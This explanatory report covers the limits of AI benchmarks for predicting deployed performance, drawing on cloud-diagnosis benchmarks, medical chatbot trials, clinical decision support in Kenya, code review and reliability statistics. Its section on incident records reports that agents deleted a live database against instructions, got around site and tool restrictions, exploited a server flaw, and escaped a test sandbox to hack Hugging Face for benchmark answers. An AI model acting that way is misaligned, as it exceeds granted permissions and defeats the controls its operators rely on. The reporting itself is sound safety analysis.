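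Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives models the logs, alerts and configuration files from 59 Kubernetes incidents. In one, users can't reach a website because a network rule blocks all traffic to its front end, and the model has to name that rule. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. With 59 incidents the standard error could be as high as 6.5 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

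These scores average the credit a model earns on each incident, so they don't show the share of incidents it diagnosed. A model gets zero if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the number of true causes divided by the number of causes it listed. In an incident with a single cause, a model that lists the right cause and one wrong one gets 0.5. A score of 47% could therefore come from a model that gives perfect answers to 47% of incidents and scores zero on the rest, or from one that finds the cause in 94% of them but always adds a wrong one. An engineer would find the second model far more useful, at least if checking two possible causes is quick.

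Some of the extra causes marked wrong are debatable. The testers created certain faults with a program designed to disrupt systems, and models lost marks for naming that program alongside the component it had disrupted, even though the program was the origin of the fault in the laboratory. Models that investigated for longer tended to make this kind of mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5, and scored 30%.

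ITBench-AA grades only the final list, while *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also grades the investigation. It contains 754 faults of 57 types, created in two test applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. For each fault, the benchmark includes a record of what 12 diagnostic tools would return, so every model can investigate the same frozen fault in its own way. The software logs what each model looks at.

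For each fault, the researchers listed the facts a model would need to justify the diagnosis, allowing for different ways to establish it. In one case, the shop's currency service stops responding because a routing rule sends traffic only to copies of the service labelled "production", and no copy has that label. To justify this diagnosis, a model has to find that the rule has no destinations, then compare the rule with the labels. It can read the two separately or in one configuration file. A model that reads the rule but never checks the labels may still name the right cause, but it hasn't confirmed it.

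GPT-5 named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68% of cases in each application. It did so without having collected the necessary evidence in 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all ticket cases, which is nearly half of its correct diagnoses. It collected all the evidence but reached the wrong conclusion in only 3.9% of shop cases and 1.5% of ticket cases. Qwen3-14B, a small model, showed the reverse pattern, collecting all the evidence but reaching the wrong conclusion in 21.7% of shop cases.

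One objection is that the evidence requirement could be too strict. Wang and colleagues checked 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models, including GPT-5. In 73 of them, the model stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it guessed from ambiguous evidence. Only five reached the cause by a valid route the researchers had not foreseen.

Experienced engineers also recognise faults from a single error message, and stopping there saves time if the message almost always means the same thing. But the models in this test chose from a list of possible components and fault types, which makes a guess from one message much more likely to succeed. On a real network, the fault may not be on any list. A repair also requires knowing the exact setting to change, so a model that has never looked at the setting isn't ready to make the change, even if its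 diagnosis is right.

The average also hid differences between easy and hard faults. In the ticket system, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the faults the researchers classed as easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which involved overloaded processors and slow or faulty network connections. In the shop, it diagnosed 45% of the hard faults. Rankings also changed between the applications. GLM-5.1 led on the shop with 78% but fell to 53% on the ticket system, behind GPT-5. If results differ this much between two applications in one benchmark, the operator should expect at least as much variation between a benchmark and its own network.

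Grading by similarity of wording can be more misleading than grading the final answer alone. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Models received each incident's title and a summary of its symptoms, then wrote a cause and a remedy. The benchmark scores these against the engineers' own text with four measures. Three count shared words or phrases. The fourth, BERTScore, compares embeddings, so it can give credit for similar meanings in different words.

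In one incident, Google customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A model incorrectly gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". The answer still scored well because descriptions of causes often include the effect too, and the model had repeated the effect from the summary it was given.

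Tran and colleagues then judged 375 predicted causes from three models by hand and found 26.4% correct. Only seven of those 99 correct answers were precise. The hand check also showed a difference between models that the automatic measure, BERTScore, did not. GPT-4.1 gave correct remedies for 49 of 125 incidents and Qwen3-32B for 28, but their average BERTScores across the five systems were 77.8 and 78.0 respectively.

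The three cloud benchmarks all claim to test the diagnosis of incidents, but their best results look nothing alike:

| Benchmark | What the model can see | What earns full marks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Files recorded during the incident | Every true cause and no others | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Answers from diagnostic tools | The right component and fault type | 78% in the shop (GLM-5.1), 68% in the ticket system (GPT-5) |
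| CloudIR-Bench, causes checked by hand | A summary of the symptoms | The same cause that the engineers gave | 27% (GPT-4.1) |

The benchmarks tested different models, which accounts for some of the spread. The low result on CloudIR-Bench is also partly due to the task itself, since a summary of symptoms often doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause. An operator who saw only one of these figures would get a poor idea of how well models diagnose cloud faults in general.

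### Correlation and factor studies

With enough models and benchmarks, researchers can measure how closely the scores agree. The simplest way is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two benchmarks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, and opposite orders give −1.

For the nine models in the GSMA's January 2026 data, the rank correlation between TeleQnA and TeleLogs is 0.60. Much of the disagreement comes from GPT-5 mini, which scored 52.2% on TeleQnA. That is 26 points below the small model gpt-oss-20b, which GPT-5 mini beat on the other three benchmarks. A result this odd may come from a fault in the test, such as answers in a format that the grader couldn't read. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation rises to 0.95. But among the four models with the best TeleQnA scores,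 the correlation is about 0.5, because those models are almost level on TeleQnA and far apart on TeleLogs.

The high figure therefore mostly reflects the difference between strong and weak models, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling. An operator needs a benchmark to help it choose between leading models, not to show that a leading model beats one that can run on a laptop. Among leading models, the correlation is weaker, and four models are too few to estimate it.

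Factor analysis extends this idea to many benchmarks at once. It tries to explain their correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. With a single factor, each score would be

score = loading × general ability + remainder

where the loading is how strongly that benchmark depends on the general ability. If a group of benchmarks agree with one another more than this formula predicts, they may share a second factor, such as skill at using tools.

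Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, though only 96 configurations had all 12 scores. Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work, measure something the other eight don't. The four were GDPval, Terminal-Bench, τ²-bench and its successor for banking, τ³-Banking. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

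The structural test counted a factor only if it accounted for more variation in the scores than factors extracted from random numbers usually do. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for 0.91 of a benchmark, below the random-data threshold of 1.57. By this rule, there is one general ability, and the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own. Adjusting for the models' release dates did not change that.

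In the predictive test, Zhu checked whether several factors predict a missing score better than one average does. Zhu removed each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

The two tests seem to disagree because they have different thresholds for detecting an effect. Scores on TeleLogs might depend mostly on general ability and slightly on skill at reading tables of measurements, which a few other benchmarks also require. That slight dependence could be too weak to count as a second factor, especially with only 96 configurations, but still improve a forecast.

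The three factors improved forecasts for the other eight benchmarks as well, so the predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. The result also depends on the forecasting method. Using three factors improved forecasts that added up weighted scores but worsened those based on decision trees, which were less accurate in either case. For τ²-bench alone, the interval for the improvement includes zero. Saturation might contribute to that, since there is little variation to predict when many models score nearly the same.

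Release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two benchmarks can correlate even if they require quite different skills. Adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for that drop includes zero. The study therefore gives no precise estimate of how much the benchmarks would agree among models released at the same time, which is the comparison that matters to a buyer.

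Studies like this can help an operator avoid paying for redundant tests. If a new telecom benchmark ranks current models exactly as a general one does, it adds little to the choice between them. But a high correlation doesn't indicate how often a model fails, as the rebuilt ImageNet showed, or whether either benchmark matches the job. Two tests made from the same 3GPP documents could agree closely and both leave out the operator's equipment.

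The GSMA's January data cover nine models and four benchmarks, too few for a convincing factor analysis. The GSMA could make one possible by testing several dozen models on all seven of its current benchmarks under the same conditions and publishing the results for every item. Researchers could then check whether models that do well on TeleQnA also write better configurations than other models of the same age.

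## Trials with users and records of deployed systems

Benchmarks can agree closely with one another and still predict poorly what happens when people use a model at work. Testing their predictive validity requires evidence from use: trials in which people do a task with and without a model, professionals' assessments of its work, and records of what deployed systems have done. Some of the strongest trials are in medicine.

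### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and responded as if it had happened to them at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

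The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 answers from each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
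|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. This was significantly worse than the control group, who had no model, though according to the paper's abstract it was "no better". The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action, which participants did 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

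Participants often left out important details, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. Many participants then failed to include that condition in their own answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people without medical training had to work out which to believe. The models also gave inconsistent advice: two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

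Real patients can answer follow-up questions that the trial's written scenarios don't cover, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The data date from August to October 2024, and newer models that produce better follow-up questions might do much better. The 34.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how people would do with a current model. The trial still shows that a model capable of giving the right answer can fail to help the person using it.

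A telecom engineer could have a similar problem. Benchmarks such as TeleLogs give the model the measurements it needs, but an engineer describing a fault in a chat window might not mention that somebody replaced an antenna the day before. Engineers know much more about networks than the participants knew about medicine, so they would probably leave out less and reject more of the bad suggestions.

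### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored at least 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Their exam accuracy was higher than their users' accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons, and several times a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

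A lower score with users isn't surprising, since only the exam offers answer options. It is more worrying that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on each scenario. This may partly be noise, because 236 questions over ten scenarios leave only about 24 for each. With only three models, the comparison also can't establish whether models with higher exam scores help people more. However, GPT-4o had a 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing the right action when tested without users, yet its users did not do significantly better than people with no model.

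Simulated users did little better as predictors. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, much as τ-bench uses one to play a customer. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

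When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing an action in one scenario than in another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. The margins of error are wide because each model had only ten scenarios, but these simulations clearly could not replace a trial with people.

This doesn't prove that the simulated customers in τ²-bench are equally misleading, since they have a simulated phone to keep them on track, while the simulated patients had only a written scenario. Still, an operator choosing a helpline model should treat a 99% score with simulated customers as a reason to try the model with real callers, rather than as a forecast of how many it will help.

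### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o did much better in a different role. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

AI Consult runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's electronic record. When the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of local guidelines and examples of how serious different problems are. The model returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red shows a warning that the clinician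 must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong in the British trial, because a trained clinician has already examined the patient and recorded the findings, and nobody has to think of a question.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits, and those without handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. During the main study period, in March and April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

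These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that clinicians would need to use the tool in 18.1 visits to avoid one diagnostic error and in 13.9 to avoid one treatment error. Together, the figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits without the tool to 29% with it, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Much of the work went into the system around the model. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. In the new version, Penda's engineers had to stop acknowledged warnings from triggering more warnings. They also cut the average response time to under three seconds after clinicians found that advice was arriving too late. Penda relaxed the criteria for red warnings about missing medical history, because full compliance would have required too big a change in how its clinicians worked.

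Even then, clinicians ignored many warnings in the first month. Penda responded by appointing a champion at each clinic, coaching individuals and showing clinicians how their use of the warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool, but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda didn't randomise the coaching, and the software improved over the same period, so the separate effect of the coaching is uncertain.

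OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, though the physicians' blinding gives some protection against bias. The physicians saw only the written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the improvement could be in the notes and not in the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is a less likely explanation for the reduction in errors than fuller notes are.

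### The later trial with patients

Patients' health matters more than the quality of their records. In the first study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in a follow-up call eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested the tool again in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. A panel of experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

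After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool. The adjustment had to correct for a large imbalance, since one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. Because the direction of the estimate depends on this adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit.

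The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients, but it didn't rule out a worthwhile effect. Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

The records improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. This result alone would have looked like a clear success.

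Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced the tool's effect.

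Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, as did one group in the British trial. The versions may have differed, but it would have been hard to predict from general medical benchmark scores that a similar model would leave members of the public no better off and help clinicians make fewer recorded errors. The operator can therefore learn little about a model in one product from a trial of the same model in another. A system that checks an engineer's planned change before it goes live could be useful even if the same model is a poor adviser in a chat window. The operator would also have to measure dropped calls and repeat faults, since the writing in repair tickets could improve while the network stayed the same.

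### Code that passes the tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because a project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, can review the same code that a benchmark tests. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 code changes that AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

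The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Dividing a model's acceptance rate by this figure adjusts for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. If they approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

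Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human-written changes. The 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so the 50% in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The published margins of error do not include this uncertainty, but the gap is too large for it to be the whole explanation.

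Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, and others because they damaged another part of the program or didn't solve the original problem. A company that only wants working code might accept many of the first kind, though they could need more maintenance later. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. The result therefore shows how much work remained after a pass, but not how much the models could achieve with feedback.

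The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and they ignored the projects' requirement that programmers supply tests with their changes, which favoured the models. They may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes.

The study assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A check of this assumption reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI's audit found faults far more often, but it covered only tasks that were hard for its o3 model. The newer check was also small, so the true share of tasks where a valid change failed the tests could be nearly 20%.

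In network configuration, too, a model might stop dropped calls between cells 17 and 18 by adding the missing neighbour entry, but leave an obsolete entry in place and ignore the operator's naming rules. A test that checks only for the new entry would pass this change, but an engineer might reject it. In a pilot, the operator could record the reason for each rejection, because a naming error and a change that would cut off another cell need very different responses.

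### Fault diagnosis at a network equipment maker

*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the one operators face. Westermo, a Swedish company, runs automatic tests on its network devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search logs from several devices to find out whether the product, the test software or the test equipment caused the failure.

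The researchers built two versions of a diagnostic system with GPT-5.4. One used a single agent, and the other used a coordinating agent that divided the work among specialised agents. Both could retrieve test records and logs, and both wrote reports giving a likely cause, evidence and next steps. Six Westermo practitioners assessed the reports on two real failures.

The practitioners' ratings for perceived correctness, usefulness and trust each ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. They preferred the single agent's report on one failure and the other system's report on the second. One said nobody would have noticed if the reports had been randomised.

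The users saw little value in the reports for simple or familiar failures, but thought less experienced colleagues might benefit from them. They particularly valued the evidence section, which pointed them to relevant logs before they had to accept or reject the proposed cause. The systems' stated confidence was hard to interpret because nobody had calibrated it.

They also warned that a plausible mistake could affect an investigation even after an engineer set the report aside. If a report wrongly describes part of the network as normal, the engineer may not think to look there. A benchmark that counts wrong answers does not measure this harm, which depends on how the engineer reacts to the error.

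The researchers also ran each system 30 times on each failure, 120 runs in all. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.07 per report, compared with 130 seconds and $0.15 for the more complicated system. The single agent's conclusions were also more consistent across runs, though not necessarily correct.

This pre-deployment study involved only two failures and six people, so it can't give a success rate for live diagnosis. It is more useful for deciding what a deployed report should look like. For instance, linking evidence directly to the logs would let an engineer check the diagnosis quickly.

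Telecoms operators can't calculate a success rate from either the live-network trials behind TeleCom-Bench or the GSMA's account of harmful suggested fixes. The benchmark includes only successful runs, and the GSMA's account doesn't give the number of sound fixes.

The operator could produce its own figures by copying a method from Penda. The model would diagnose live faults for a few weeks with its answers hidden, and engineers would later compare them with what had fixed each fault. This would cost little and put no customers at risk, but it wouldn't show how engineers respond to the model's advice. To measure that, the operator could randomly give half its engineers access to the model and compare repair times, repeat faults and harmful changes between the two groups.

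### What incident records can show

Trials with a few hundred or a few thousand cases can easily miss rare, serious failures that incident records can reveal. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions to make no changes. This single case shows that a written instruction may not stop an agent that has permission to delete data. An operator could therefore withhold that permission, whatever the model's benchmark scores.

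*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes less damaging behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like deployments where the model uses the web.

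These cases are relevant to network management because an agent there will also run into limits, such as a locked setting or an expired login, and a grader that checks only the final state wouldn't detect whether the agent had bypassed them.

Incident records can't show how often a failure happens unless somebody also counts the uses. Suppose one network agent has caused three reported outages in 30,000 changes, and another has caused one in 1,000. The first agent has more reported outages, but its rate per change is a tenth of the second's.

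Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three earlier incidents, involving six runs, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026). The review followed a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a benchmark.

The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. Four of them affected the same organisation, so they probably shared a cause. Counting those four as one incident gives three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. If the incidents were independent, three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. This range applies only to cybersecurity tests, in which models are often asked to break into systems. A customer-service agent could have a much lower rate, while an agent with broad control over a live network could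 have a higher one.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how carefully people look for them. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old logs, and the earliest had happened months before. A company that never checks its logs may report none. Public records probably favour dramatic failures, since a deleted database attracts more attention than a slightly wrong antenna setting that reduces call quality for weeks.

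An operator that deploys a model should therefore log every change the model attempts, including those that engineers block, and audit a random sample for unreported harm. It should keep the same records for changes made by engineers. People also cause outages, as happened at AT&T in 2024, so the operator should compare how often the model and engineers make similar mistakes, adjusting for the difficulty and risk of their changes.

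## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Even a benchmark with no faulty items, no leaks and completely realistic tasks would provide limited evidence about rare failures, because a short test will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. The hypothetical operator can calculate this limit.

### What a perfect score can rule out

If a model fails a share p of all tasks of some kind, and each trial is an independent draw from those tasks, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

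(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3 / n

A model that passed all 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench could still have a failure rate of up to 2.6%, or 26 failures a day at 1,000 uses a day. This is an upper bound, so the model might also never fail. If the model failed one task, which is roughly how many the leading models failed, the bound would rise to about 4.1%.

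| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures at that rate, with 1,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 every 100 days |

A model must be much better than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing such a test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. This gives a vendor a reason to keep testing. If 20 versions of a model each fail on average once in 1,000 uses, which is too often to support the claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 trials without a failure. The operator should therefore ask how many tests the vendor ran, as well as what the best result was.

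Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, turn a clean run into a forecast. For someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. If we count tasks instead of hours, a system that has completed 114 tasks without a failure has a 10% chance of getting through a day of 1,000 uses without one, and a system that has completed 3,000 has a 75% chance. The operator may have good reasons to be more optimistic, but they have to come from evidence other than the test.

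### Reruns, related items and changed conditions

Reruns of the same task should not be counted as new tasks when bounding the failure rate. Running 114 tasks 100 times each produces 11,400 attempts, and counting them all would give an incorrect bound of 3/11,400, or 0.026%. Suppose a model always passes 98% of all possible tasks and always fails the other 2%. There is a 10% chance that a random set of 114 tasks contains none that it fails. The model would then pass all 11,400 attempts, even though its true failure rate is about 76 times that bound.

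As Milletarì and Kundu's formula implies, reruns reduce only the uncertainty from variation between attempts at the same task. NIST's *New Report* (2026) compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%, one about simple data tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Reruns would therefore help more with the logic questions.

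Related items, such as several about one alarm log, weaken the bound too. A standard correction from survey sampling gives the equivalent number of independent items as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of items in each related group and r is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose 3,000 fault-finding items come from 100 alarm logs, with 30 items per log. If r is 0.1, they are worth about 770 independent items, and the bound after a clean run rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If the model always gets either all or none of the items about a log right, they are worth only 100, and the bound is 3%. A clean run can't show which case applies, since results that never vary give no information about their correlation. It's safer to write fewer items about each log and use more logs.

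Events in field records can be related too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyzes California reports of test cars leaving self-driving mode. Waymo's monthly counts, adjusted for mileage, varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. The apparent fall in Waymo's rate was 1.9 standard errors when independence was assumed, but only 1.3 after correcting for the extra variation, which could easily be chance.

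A bound also applies only to the operational profile that the trials represent, meaning the mix of inputs and conditions. Suppose 2,970 of the operator's 3,000 clean trials involve radio cells and 30 involve the core network, which connects calls for all the cells. Thirty clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 10 for core changes. If a tenth of the changes in deployment are core changes, the overall failure rate could be about 1 in 100, ten times the bound calculated from all 3,000 trials. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could yet convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

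One response is to restrict the product to conditions that the tests covered. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point to ISO 21448, a car industry safety standard that emphasises defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when the system has left them, and switching to a safe fallback. A network agent could do this by passing any fault that involves equipment missing from the tests to an engineer.

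The bound also applies only to the version tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* requires measured results for the exact configuration in use, and retesting of anything a new model, prompt, tool or workflow might affect. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to ordinary software leaves most of the program untouched, but this is much harder with a retrained language model because training can alter its behaviour on any input. An operator whose vendor updates the model every two months might need another 3,000 trials after each update, or a contract that lets it keep the old version.

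### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

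Fixing faults found in testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only convincing check Littlewood and Strigini saw was another long run without failure.

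They allow that software this reliable may be possible, and cite the telephone switches of the Bell system in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can confirm this level of reliability until a product has had a great deal of use.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested in far less time than the gap between inputs. Testers can then get through many years' worth of inputs quickly. For network repairs, the supply of real faults would limit this approach. If a simulated repair took one minute, 100 simulators could run 300,000 repairs in 50 hours, but an operator that recorded 50 suitable faults a day would need more than 16 years to collect that many. Simulated variations on fewer faults would be related items, with the problem described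 above.

Somebody also has to grade the results. Experts needed 10.8 minutes per task in the tool-calling audit, so checking 3,000 attempts at that rate would take 540 hours. An automatic grader is faster, but the zero-failure bound assumes that it detects every failure. If it misses half of them, 3,000 recorded passes rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence would depend more on whether the harness and the grader were completely trustworthy.

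The level of reliability that testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. The 1993 paper is often misread as setting a universal limit of around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, a mistake the 2011 article also corrects. For language models, a testing budget is probably better spent on realistic faults and careful grading than on computing time.

### Letting other safeguards carry part of the argument

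Aircraft are far safer than their software tests alone could prove. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, estimates that if critical aircraft systems failed as often as testing could rule out, with every failure causing a crash, there would be around 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year. The actual number of accidents was about 40, from all causes. One reason is that a software failure usually has to get past other safeguards before anyone is hurt. Bishop writes this as

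accident rate = failure rate × chance that a failure causes an accident

If one in 1,000 changes proposed by a model is harmful and an independent check stops 99% of those, one in 100,000 proposed changes is harmful and reaches the network. Testing the model has to establish only the first of these rates. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommended designing the surrounding system so that software need not be ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection than that had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

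The second number is easy to overestimate. Bishop estimates that duplicate programs written by different teams improve reliability by no more than a factor of 100, and human intervention under stress by perhaps a factor of ten. Programs written independently still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and identical copies are worse. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. Their software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway.

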